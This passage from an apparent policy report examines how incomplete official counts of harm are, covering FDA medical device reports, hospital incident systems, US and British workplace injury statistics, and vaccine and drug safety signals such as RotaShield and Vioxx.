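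Many companies were not complying. A third of the device firms the FDA inspected had never heard of the rule. In testimony later that year, GAO (1989) said that only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. GAO could not tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because some may have had nothing to report. One company that did have incidents to report made a home monitor for people at risk of apnea (pauses in breathing). According to GAO's *A Case Study of a Home Apnea Monitor*, the company received at least 70 complaints linking the monitor to deaths between 1983 and 1989 and did not fully comply with the reporting rule. FDA staff inspected the company eight times from 1984 to 1989 but did not identify the problem until four years after the rule took effect.

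Congress then extended the duty to hospitals and other facilities, and its budget office predicted about 40,000 extra reports a year. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), the FDA received about 3,200 a year from facilities between 1992 and 1995, and at least 57% of those were not legally required. Most of the unnecessary reports were about malfunctions, or about injuries that the facility should have reported only to the manufacturer. In a 1993 survey of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% knew about the requirements. The FDA did not publish its final regulation until December 1995. Hospital staff also worried that a report could be used against them in a lawsuit, particularly if the user had made a mistake.

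Over the same four years, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA and facilities reported 978, or 16% as many. The two groups followed different rules, so 16% can't be taken as the share of required reports that facilities filed. Manufacturers had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they believed the device was not to blame. Facilities had to report only deaths in which they thought a device might have played a part. An FDA official described the difference between the two counts as a gross estimate of possible underreporting, and the agency had not tried to find out how much of it was actual underreporting.

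Manufacturers' reports rose from about 19,000 a year in 1987–90 to more than 70,600 a year in 1991–94. Hospitals may have caused some of that increase by telling manufacturers about more injuries, as the new law required. But silicone breast implants accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports in 1992–94, and the FDA did not systematically record how manufacturers learned of events. GAO therefore could not say how much of the increase resulted from the new requirement.

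The FDA was not ready for so many reports. Between March 1994 and April 1995 it built up a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports, many of which it did not enter into its system until 1996. The law had improved disclosure, one of the six filters, but delays at a later filter, entry into the database, cancelled part of the gain, at least for a time.

### Late reports and missing ones

More recent research on compliance deals with deadlines. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined first reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, they compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal in which the study appeared, gives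 these results:

| Time from the manufacturer's notification to the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |
| Total | 4,432,548 | 100% |

BMJ Group counts over 1.2 million reports as missing the deadline, but more than half of those have unusable dates, and some of these may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, which is 13.5% of all reports, or 16% of those with valid dates. Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months. Manufacturers were late with 7% of death reports, 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports.

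Three companies sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%), according to Schneider. Late reports also tended to come in large batches. Reports about one glucose monitor made up 7% of all late reports in the study, and they all arrived in the month its manufacturer issued a recall. Everhart told the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ) that the bunching suggests companies are holding on to information, "maybe not in a nefarious way" (AHCJ, *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025).

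This design can measure lateness only among reports that manufacturers eventually filed, so it misses events they never reported. A company that reported only half of its events, each on the 29th day, would have a perfect record. The 71% therefore applies only to filed reports and does not mean that the FDA hears about 71% of events in time.

BD's explanation shows how an unreported event can become a late report. A spokesman told MedTech Dive that the company's reports in the study came from a review of 2 million service records, some from 2018, rather than from customer complaints. The review, he said, followed an inspection in March 2020. If he is right, a study done just before the inspection would have missed these events, and BD's record would have looked better. BD may have had around 150,000 late reports, a quarter of the 600,000 total. Nobody knows how many similar events remain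 in the service records of companies that have not searched them.

Reporters from ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports about its sleep apnea machines and ventilators before it notified the FDA. Philips recalled more than 15 million of the devices in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down.

### Deaths filed under another category

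A report can arrive on time and still get little attention. The FDA says it reviews all device reports, but *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that FDA staff manually review every report of a death but lack the capacity to do this for most others. Whether the sender classifies an event as a death, an injury or a malfunction can therefore affect whether FDA staff manually review the report.

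*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021), a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, examined these classifications. The researchers used software to search almost three decades of reports for phrases such as "patient expired", and found 290,141 that described a serious injury or death. Senders had classified 151,145 of these as deaths. The researchers read a sample of the other 139,000 and estimated that the patient had died in 23% of them, or about 31,600 reports. That would bring the total to about 182,700 deaths, of which senders had filed 17% under another category, not 23% as ICIJ states.

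The FDA objected that a report belongs in the death category only if the sender thinks the device caused or may have contributed to the death. Many of the disputed reports were about high-risk devices, whose users are often very ill already. The objection is reasonable for some of the 31,600, because the researchers counted patients who had died, whether or not a device caused the death. But according to the study, the FDA requires the death category when the cause is unknown. The proportion of deaths misclassified is probably below 17%, but these data don't show how far below.

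Some researchers try to correct death counts with a multiplier based on the reporting rate for all adverse device events. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an Australian estimate that only 0.5% of these events are officially reported. Germany recorded 184 device-related deaths from 2005 to 2015, or about 17 a year, and multiplying by 200 gives more than 3,000 a year. The study warns that this figure is probably too high, because people report fatal events more often than others.

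### What hospitals' own systems miss

A hospital can report harm only if it knows about it. The US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which audits the department's programmes, has twice tested how much of this harm hospitals know about. The tests covered harm from any kind of medical care, including drugs, surgery and infections as well as devices.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) drew on a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and coding specialists screened the medical records for signs of harm, such as a diagnosis that the patient did not have on admission. Physicians then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 harmful events. The inspector general described each event to the hospital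 involved and asked whether an incident reporting system there had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%). The systems had missed 16 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled the patient.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018, in HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The physicians found 299 events, and hospitals provided information on 266 of them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49% of the events, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had captured another 16%. Hospitals had captured the remaining 35%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

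| | October 2008 patients | October 2018 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Systems counted | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
| Time between harm and question | About 2 years | About 5 years |

Hospitals probably did improve, but the change from 86% to 49% overstates how much better their staff became at reporting. The later study explicitly counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. The earlier study also accepted some specialised records, such as infection logs, so the methods differ in degree. In the 2008 sample, nurses had filed 31 of the 40 reports. In the 2018 sample, reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring 40%, and both are forms of active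 surveillance. Much of the gain may have come from hospitals looking for harm, or from the inspector general counting what they found, rather than from staff choosing to report a larger share of events. The longer delay before the later study could have made the improvement look smaller, since hospitals may have lost some records by 2023. Both studies also have the usual limits of record review, and the physicians may have blamed medical care for some harm that the patients' illnesses caused.

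### Harm that staff do not count as harm

Hospitals had a legal duty in both periods. To take part in Medicare, a hospital must track "adverse patient events" and analyse their causes, but the federal regulations did not define the term. None of the 34 hospitals interviewed for the 2012 report kept a list of events that staff had to report.

Their administrators thought that staff had not seen most of the missed events as reportable, sometimes because there was no obvious mistake or because the harm was mild, common or a known side effect. These events made up 62% of the whole 2008 sample. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would do it. Reporting all of that 25% would have raised the capture rate only from 14% to 38%. Staff had reported every fall in the sample, but just one of 17 events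 involving catheters, such as infections.

Ten years later, hospitals gave similar explanations. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and for 18%, capturing such events was not the hospital's standard practice. Severe events were no more likely to be captured than temporary harm. In general practice, by contrast, doctors seem more willing to report severe drug reactions than mild ones.

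Many staff evidently use incident reports to record mistakes, whereas the inspector general counted harm from care whether or not anyone had made a mistake. Physicians judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the 2018 events. A hospital that defined incidents as preventable events and recorded every one would therefore miss 57% of the inspector general's events. Those events would be unreported under the inspector general's definition but out of scope under the hospital's, and the law left open which definition to use.

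### From the hospital to the regulator

Hospitals must also report some harm to outside authorities. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report certain events, usually the most serious ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, required reports of certain infections caught in hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) traces which of the 94 captured events reached these authorities.

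| Stage | Events remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm found by reviewers, with an answer from the hospital | 266 | |
| Definitely captured by the hospital | 94 | 35% |
| Covered by a CMS or state reporting rule | 15 | 16% |
| Reported as required | 5 | 33% |

Hospitals had reported four of the nine events that CMS required them to report and one of the eight that states required, with two events falling under both rules. They had not told the states about two events that caused permanent harm or two that contributed to a patient's death. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 captured events, mostly so that others could learn from them.

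Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate. A standard 95% interval around five in 15 runs from about 12% to 62%. The inspector general also treated "don't know" as not reported, so the true number reported may be a little higher than five. Some of the failures seem to have been honest errors. One hospital did not report a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a serious bowel infection, because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals had a financial reason to report such infections, since CMS can cut Medicare payments by 1% for those that do not routinely do so.

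Hospitals also underreported in the earlier sample, from October 2008. States required them to report 35 of the 293 events, and they reported three. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that hospitals' own systems had not identified most of the unreported ones, and concluded that detection was a bigger problem than failure to report known events. Non-compliance also mattered in the 2018 sample, where hospitals had captured all 15 reportable events but failed to report ten of them.

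We can use the 2018 figures to compare remedies if we assume that the reporting rules covered 16% of uncaptured events, as they did for captured events. With full compliance and no other change, hospitals would have reported 15 of the 266 events instead of five. If they had captured every event but complied at the same rate as before, they would have reported about 14. With both perfect capture and full compliance, they would have reported about 42, and the other 224 would still have been outside the rules. On the same assumption, hospitals reported 5 of 42 reportable events, or about 12%, compared with 3 of 35, or about 9%, in the 2008 sample.

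A legal duty to report most directly addresses non-compliance, if people know about the rule and someone checks whether they follow it. Under the early device rules, neither condition was reliably met. Everhart and colleagues recommend warning letters and follow-up enforcement, and suggest that the FDA could publish a list of manufacturers or devices with many late reports.

Lawmakers can also fix a narrow or vague definition. In 2012 the inspector general recommended a common list of reportable harms, and in 2025 it recommended that federal agencies agree on definitions. But a wider definition brings in more reports for someone to read, which can lead to a backlog like the FDA's backlog of malfunction reports.

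A legal duty to report is less effective when harm goes undetected. A duty that begins when the reporter becomes aware of an event gives nobody a reason to look for more events, and the same would be true of a law that required AI developers to report only the incidents they knew about. It could even discourage looking, since each discovery creates a legal obligation and perhaps a lawsuit. BD searched its service records after an inspection, and the reporting deadline alone had not led it to do so. Regulators can require such searches or carry out their own, but that is active surveillance. In 2025 the inspector general recommended that CMS make sure hospital inspectors gave priority to the existing duty to track harm, but closed the recommendation that November without CMS having carried it out.

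Serious falls in nursing homes come closer to a test of compliance alone, because a fall that puts a resident in hospital is hard to overlook and leaves little doubt that it was harmful. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation among their Medicare residents. Agencies that care for patients at home failed to report more than half. The nursing homes' capture rate of 57% is still far above the 5% to 20% typical of serious drug reactions.

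## How many workplace injuries are missing from official counts?

American employers must by law record injuries, and two separately kept lists cover many of the same cases. Researchers have matched these lists person by person in eight states and used capture-recapture to estimate how many injuries are missing from both. Their results led to a dispute with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes the official count.

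### Two lists of the same injuries

The official count comes from the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), private employers reported 2.4 million cases in 2025, of which 842,500 kept the worker off work for at least a day.

Suppose a warehouse worker strains her back lifting a crate and misses two weeks. She first has to tell a supervisor. The employer's record-keeper then has to decide whether the injury is recordable. An injury is recordable if it arose from work and led to lost or restricted workdays, loss of consciousness or treatment beyond first aid. Recordable injuries go into a log required by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Early the next year, if the Bureau has sampled that workplace, the employer copies the figures from the log into the survey.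 The Bureau then weights the responses to represent all the workplaces the survey covers.

The Bureau asks employers for these figures, so the last step is a kind of active surveillance. But the earlier steps are passive, and the survey can't include an injury that the worker didn't report or the employer didn't record in the log.

The second list comes from workers' compensation. Each state runs its own system, and many pay for lost earnings only after a waiting period, typically three or seven days, so the back injury would qualify but a sprain that kept her out for one day would not. The worker has a financial reason to file a claim, but she loses no benefits if her employer fails to log the injury. Boden and Ozonoff add that keeping the log is usually a small part of someone's job, and that person may never have learned the rules. Compensation records also miss cases. In one study they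 cite, fewer than 60% of eligible workers with muscle and joint disorders had filed for income benefits, and many said they had sick leave or other benefits instead.

### Michigan and six other states

The first study to match the lists across a whole state was by Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National* *Surveillance System?* (2006). They used names, ages, dates and employers to match Michigan cases from 1999 to 2001. Michigan employers had to report a disability to the compensation system only if it lasted more than seven days, so the researchers compared only cases with longer absences than that. The figures are yearly averages:

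| Cases with more than 7 days away | In the survey | On either list | Estimated total | Missed by the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 26,292 | 66,020 | 80,399 | 60–67% |
| Illnesses | 4,508 | 13,359 | 14,634 | 66–69% |
| All | 30,800 | 79,379 | 95,033 | 61–68% |

The lower percentage in each row counts only cases recorded on at least one of the two lists, so it doesn't depend on whether the lists are independent. The higher percentage also includes the capture-recapture estimate of cases on neither list.

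Rosenman and colleagues then applied the 68% to every recordable case in Michigan, which raised the annual total from about 282,000 to 869,000. This extrapolation is much weaker, because the cases they had matched made up only 11% of the survey's total, and employers may be better or worse at logging injuries that cause no lost work time. A cruder comparison in the same study covered cases of every length. For each company, it used the largest case count in any of five databases, assuming that the smaller lists contained the same people. By that measure, the survey captured 74% of cases, but the true rate was probably lower because the lists surely contained some different people.

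The Michigan compensation list also included about 22,000 disputed claims a year, which didn't record the number of days lost. State officials estimated that three quarters of them involved at least seven lost days. Any shorter cases included in the comparison would have made the survey look less complete than it was.

Boden and Ozonoff matched paid workers' compensation claims to survey records from Minnesota, New Mexico, Oregon, Washington, West Virginia and Wisconsin for 1998 to 2001. They kept only injuries that outlasted each state's waiting period. In Washington, 104,664 injuries were on both lists, 95,590 were only on the compensation list and 5,648 were only in the survey. If the lists are independent, another 5,159 were on neither, and the survey captured 52% of the total.

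Over the four years in all six states, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the survey missed almost 340,000 of about 847,000 injuries, or 40%. Compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 appeared in neither source. The share of injuries the survey captured ranged from 51% in New Mexico to 76% in West Virginia, after adjustment for differences between workers, injuries and employers. Boden and Ozonoff had not expected so much variation, because the survey uses the same rules nationwide. Compensation records were most complete in Washington and West Virginia, where a single public insurer sold all the insurance. Elsewhere the state had to gather claims from many insurers, which gives cases more chances to get lost, though Boden and Ozonoff had no direct evidence that this was the reason.

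### If the two lists are not independent

These capture-recapture estimates assume that the two lists are independent, which is hard to believe here. In some workplaces the same person fills in the survey and handles the compensation claims. Some employers wrongly think that an injury belongs in the log only if it qualifies for compensation. And an injury that a worker tells nobody about will almost never be on either list.

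Boden and Ozonoff therefore recalculated their results for odds ratios of 3 and 5 between the lists. *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden's later study of California, did the same for 2007 and 2008 injuries that kept workers away from work for at least four days.

| State | Compensation capture rate, independent lists | Survey capture rate, independent lists | Survey, odds ratio 3 | Survey, odds ratio 5 |
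|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| California | 77–78% | 42–49% | 33–40% | About a third |

Dependence between the two lists makes little difference in Washington but a great deal in New Mexico. The odds ratio multiplies the number of cases on neither list. That number is small in Washington, where the compensation list alone includes nearly every case, but in New Mexico it was about one case in six even before allowing for dependence. At an odds ratio of 5, the number of injuries that the survey missed in the six states rises from almost 340,000 to more than 610,000.

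Two lists aren't enough to determine the true odds ratio, but surveys of workers give a hint. Boden and Ozonoff cite a national survey in which 55% of the work injuries that workers reported had led to compensation claims. In California, the compensation system captured 77% of injuries if the two lists were independent, a little over 60% if the odds ratio was 3, and about half if it was 5. The comparison is loose because the national survey covered other states and probably milder injuries, for which people claim less often. Still, it suggests that an odds ratio of 3, which Boden calls modest, is closer to the truth than 1. If so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey captured between 33% and 40% of these injuries in California.

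### Agriculture and the workers left out

Some harm is missing from the survey by design. It excludes the self-employed, private households and farms with fewer than 11 employees, among others. Leigh, Du and McCurdy (2014), in *An estimate of the U.S. government's undercount of nonfatal occupational injuries*, estimated that the survey missed 77.6% of injuries and illnesses in American agriculture in 2011. They started from the survey's figure and added one missing group after another:

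| Adjustment | Running total of cases | Cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the survey | 32,100 | |
| Employees on small farms | 42,770 | 10,670 |
| Farm workers missing from employment records | 49,900 | 7,130 |
| Farm owners and their families | 86,062 | 36,162 |
| Underreporting, assumed to be 40% | 143,436 | 57,374 |

Underreporting among the workers the survey covered accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. At a 40% underreporting rate, the 32,100 cases counted among these workers imply 53,500 actual cases, so about 21,400 reportable cases were missing. The other 90,000 missing cases belong to people who are excluded from the survey or missing from the employment records. If every employer in the survey had kept perfect records, the survey would have counted 37% of all farm injuries instead of 22%. Underreporting appears to account for about half of the gap in the table, partly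 because the adjustment for it comes last and applies to everyone, including people outside the survey's scope.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that are hard to check, for example that small farms and family members have the same injury rates as employees of large farms. When Leigh and colleagues moved several assumptions at once, all down or all up, they got a range of 61.5% to 88.3%. They took the 40% from earlier research, so their result isn't new evidence about how often people fail to report injuries, but it does show how many injuries an exclusion can leave out. The survey's 2025 figures still excluded small farms.

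### The Bureau's reply

The Bureau objected that some injuries only appear to be missing because the two systems have different rules. A worker who cuts his hand while making his own lunch can get compensation in some states, but the injury doesn't belong in the OSHA log. Compensation systems also pay for permanent partial disability, such as a stiff finger, even if the worker never took a day off. The survey collected names only for cases with days away from work. If an employer logged an injury as a transfer to lighter duties, the official total included it, but researchers searching for the worker's name wouldn't find it.

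Matching claims to survey records was another source of error, because compensation claims usually identify the firm, while the survey samples single sites. An injury at one branch of a restaurant chain could look as if it was missing from the survey when the Bureau had surveyed a different branch. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how many of a firm's injuries had happened at sampled sites, which required assuming that all its sites were equally dangerous and equally good at reporting.

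The Bureau also noted that the survey can miss late cases, because employers answer it early in the year after the injury, while compensation records keep changing as claims are processed. If a strain in December turns out in March to need surgery, it may come too late for the survey and never be counted.

The Bureau pointed out that other research had found only a small undercount. Some studies fall in between. Boden and Ozonoff cite one based on a national household survey, which found an injury rate 1.4 times the Bureau's. That would mean a capture rate of about 71%, near the top of the range for their six states.

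Congress held hearings and gave the Bureau money to investigate. Ruser's *Allegations of Undercounting in the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes the resulting programme, which included more matching with compensation records, interviews with employers, and the use of several sources to count amputations and cases of carpal tunnel syndrome (a nerve disorder of the wrist). The Bureau also helped Boden with his California study, which the Department of Labor paid for.

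That study tested several of the Bureau's objections. Leaving out the doubtful disability cases raised the survey's estimated capture rate by about five percentage points. Assuming that the researchers had missed 10% of the true matches raised it by less than two more. With both changes, and still assuming that the lists were independent, the estimated capture rate was just under 50%. The problem of firms with several sites is less settled. Two ways of identifying these firms gave overall results about two points apart, but Boden found a major airline and a retail chain classified as single-site firms and doubted that he had caught every such mistake.

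The Bureau also found in its employer interviews that some employers were using compensation rules to decide what to put in the log, and many were unsure who should record injuries to contract workers. The Bureau didn't interview a representative sample, so nobody knows how common these mistakes are. But such mistakes make the two lists dependent, and that dependence makes the standard estimates of the undercount too low.

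The later work showed that differences in scope and matching errors explain some of the gap but not most of it, at least in California. It did not produce a national capture rate, or establish how many cases are reported too late to be counted or whether the share missed is stable from year to year. At Michigan's capture rate of 32%, the 2.4 million cases counted in 2025 would imply a true total of 7.5 million. At 60%, the average for the other six states, the total would be 4 million. Neither figure is a sound estimate for 2025, because both rates come from cases with long absences from work in a few states about 25 years ago, and Boden and Ozonoff warn against applying their results to the whole country.

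### Sudden injuries and slow ones

Sudden injuries, such as fractures, are the most likely to be officially counted, because the worker, the employer and the doctor can all see what happened and when. In Rosenman and colleagues' comparison of companies, the survey included 90% of known injuries but only half of known illnesses. Data from one state in the Bureau's programme suggested that the survey included up to three quarters of amputations and up to half of carpal tunnel cases, though the results varied widely with the method.

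In the person-by-person match in Michigan, by contrast, the survey missed almost as large a share of injuries as of illnesses. This similarity probably reflects the method more than the true undercount of illnesses, since capture-recapture can't count a cancer or lung disease that nobody connects with the job. The count of 109,400 illnesses that employers reported for 2025 is therefore much less reliable than the count of 2.3 million injuries.

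A count that depends on employers alone can miss even the most obvious harm. A National Academy of Sciences report found in 1987 that the Bureau's survey had missed half of all sudden deaths at work. In response, the Bureau began a separate census of fatal injuries in 1992, which draws on death certificates, police reports and news stories as well as employers' records. Rosenman and colleagues recommend something similar for injuries that don't kill. The Bureau's trial with amputations and carpal tunnel syndrome showed that this is harder because hospital records often didn't show whether the injury had happened at work or whether the patient had missed a day of work.

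### Britain's household survey

Both American lists miss injuries that employers never hear about, so Boden suggests asking workers instead. Britain does this every year. Its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), compares employers' legally required reports with the Labour Force Survey, a household survey that includes questions about injuries at work. Under regulations known as RIDDOR, employers must report an injury if it keeps an employee off work for more than seven days or is on a list of specified injuries.

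In the year to March 2026, workers described about 688,000 non-fatal injuries and employers reported 58,298, or 8.5% as many, according to *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026). Most of the other injuries were not reportable. HSE breaks down the previous year's figures by length of absence. Of 680,000 injuries that year, 556,000 led to a week off or less. The remaining 124,000 passed the seven-day reporting threshold, and employers filed 59,219 reports, or 48% as many.

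The 48% is still rough, because some of the reports were about specified injuries with shorter absences, and the reports covered only employees, whereas the household figure included the self-employed. HSE's *RIDDOR Background Quality Report* (2025) gives an official estimate that employers report around half of the non-fatal injuries to employees that they are legally required to report. The survey's injury questions are designed to match that legal duty, so this estimate avoids the mismatch that makes 8.5% misleading.

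The British Trades Union Congress's *Consultation on proposals for the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* responds to a suggestion that employers report too much by pointing out that fewer than 10% of injuries led to a report, and that employers reported only about half of the injuries over the reporting threshold. Only the second figure is evidence that employers are breaking the rules, because the first depends heavily on where the government sets the threshold. Raising it from three days' absence to seven in April 2012 made no workplace safer, but it meant that employers no longer had to report injuries that caused four to seven days' absence unless they were on the specified list.

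A household survey depends on people's memories, but workers answer it whether or not their employer knew or cared about the injury. This removes the main cause of dependence between the American lists. In Britain, late reports and other corrections typically raise the first published count by only 1–2%. HSE believes it knows of virtually every reportable death at work, because officials investigate all of them and check several sources.

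The share of injuries that employers report under a legal duty can differ from half. HSE warns that reporting varies between industries, and a 1998 capture-recapture study, which Boden and Ozonoff cite, concluded that Dutch employers had reported only 35.6% of workplace injuries to the government.

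## What can a regulator still learn from an incomplete count?

Regulators use incident counts to notice new hazards, measure how large they are, follow trends, and compare companies, hospitals or products. An incomplete count can serve any of these purposes, but the capture rate must meet a different condition for each.

| Use of the count | What the capture rate must be | What happens otherwise |
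|---|---|---|
| Noticing a hazard | Above zero for the harm in question | Nobody connects the harm with the product, so no reports arrive |
| Measuring its size | Known | The same count fits a small problem or a large one |
| Following a trend | Stable over time | Better reporting looks like more harm |
| Comparing firms or products | Equal for all of them | The most conscientious reporter looks the most dangerous |

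Noticing a hazard requires less complete reporting than any other use of the count. If doctors report 6% of reactions, the typical estimate for drugs, the chance that they report none of the first 50 cases of a new reaction is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that doctors decide independently whether to report each case. If none of them suspects the drug, even 5,000 cases may produce no reports.

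### Fifteen reports about a rotavirus vaccine

The US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, the bowel obstruction described earlier, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control groups. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the CDC's vaccine advisers recommended watching for more cases.

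By 7 July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares these reports with the background rate. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 of every 100,000 infants a year with intussusception. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June. The first week after each dose, added together, comes to nearly 29,000 years of infant life, so 14 to 16 infants should have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence. VAERS had reports of 11 such cases, so at face value the count gave no sign that the vaccine was harmful.

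The CDC still recommended postponing vaccination, partly because it knew that VAERS was incomplete. About 15 cases were expected by chance and VAERS had received 11 reports, so if it captured less than about 75% of cases, the true number was higher than chance would explain.

Two other sources of data also suggested a risk. At Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare organisation in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was equivalent to 314 cases per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota the rate in that week was 292. The Kaiser rate was based on one case and the Minnesota rate on three, and the CDC acknowledged that none of the evidence was conclusive. But the three sources agreed, and waiting carried little risk because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

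The timing of the illnesses also suggested that the vaccine was the cause. Twelve of the 15 infants in the VAERS reports fell ill between three and seven days after a dose. Parents and doctors are probably more likely to report an illness that soon follows a vaccination, which would produce some clustering. But it should also have produced reports of illness in the first two days, and there were none.

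Even fewer reports had prompted a proper investigation. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) describes a study in 19 states that began on 27 May 1999, when VAERS had nine reports. The CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* dates the suspension to 16 July. According to the CDC, the advisers withdrew their recommendation of the vaccine in October, after reviewing data from several sources.

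### Six reports about a COVID-19 vaccine

In April 2021, six reports were enough to pause the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. More than 6.8 million doses had been given by then (Schuchat and Marks, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*), so there was less than one report per million doses. All six patients had a clot in the veins that drain blood from the brain and a low level of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot.

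Clots in these veins occur without any vaccine, so a handful among several million people might have been a coincidence. But a shortage of platelets usually goes with bleeding, so a severe clot in someone with very few platelets has an extremely low background rate. European regulators had linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine the week before, so American officials knew what to look for.

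*Joint CDC and FDA Statement Johnson Johnson COVID 19 Vaccine*, The Aesthetic Society's version of the announcement, states that all six reports came through VAERS and that one purpose of the pause was to alert doctors, because patients with this kind of clot need unusual treatment.

### Why reports did not expose Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was on the market from 1999 until September 2004, and tens of millions of people took it. It caused heart attacks. Many users were older people with arthritis, among whom heart attacks are fairly common anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one would usually have blamed age, smoking or blood pressure.

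Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew rofecoxib after a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for patients on a placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients on rofecoxib would have seen about three events in two years. One or two would have happened without the drug, and the doctor could not have told from any single case whether the drug had caused it. An earlier trial had already found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck had argued that naproxen was protecting the heart.

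Rofecoxib was much more dangerous to each user than RotaShield. In APPROVe it added about 72 events per 10,000 patients a year, while the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. But without the vaccine, only about one infant in 100,000 would have had intussusception in a typical week, and most of the extra cases came within a week or two of a dose. The vaccine therefore multiplied a very low background rate several times, whereas rofecoxib roughly doubled a high one.

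Passive surveillance is good at finding harms that are rare without the product, quick to appear and easy to recognise. A regulator needs a comparison group to detect that a product makes a common harm somewhat more common. This could be the placebo patients in a trial, or similar people in medical records who did not take the drug. Raising the capture rate helps less, because even a complete list of heart attacks among rofecoxib users would not have shown how many they would have had without the drug.

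### From a warning to a measurement

The reports revealed the RotaShield problem but gave almost no idea of its size. The table shows what the 11 reports of illness in the week after vaccination would have meant at different capture rates, given that about 15 cases would have occurred by chance.

| Capture rate | Actual cases in that week | Cases beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 0 |
| 50% | 22 | 7 |
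| 25% | 44 | 29 |
| 10% | 110 | 95 |

The CDC's estimate of one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants came from separate investigations that used active surveillance. The estimate also allows a rough check on VAERS. Since no infant needed more than three doses, 1.5 million doses must have gone to at least 500,000 infants, and one extra case per 10,000 would mean at least 50 cases. VAERS had 15 reports in early July, so it had probably captured less than a third of the cases by then. Reports that arrived after the announcement may have substantially raised the 47% capture-recapture estimate mentioned earlier.

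Similarly, the six clotting cases reported in 6.8 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine gave a minimum rate. That was enough to justify a pause, but weighing the danger of the clot against the danger of COVID-19 required the true rate, and therefore a search for unreported cases.

### Comparing reports with other reports

A regulator often doesn't know how many people have taken a drug, let alone what share of reactions doctors report. Disproportionality analysis avoids both problems by asking whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose a database holds these reports:

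| | Liver injury | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 10 | 90 |
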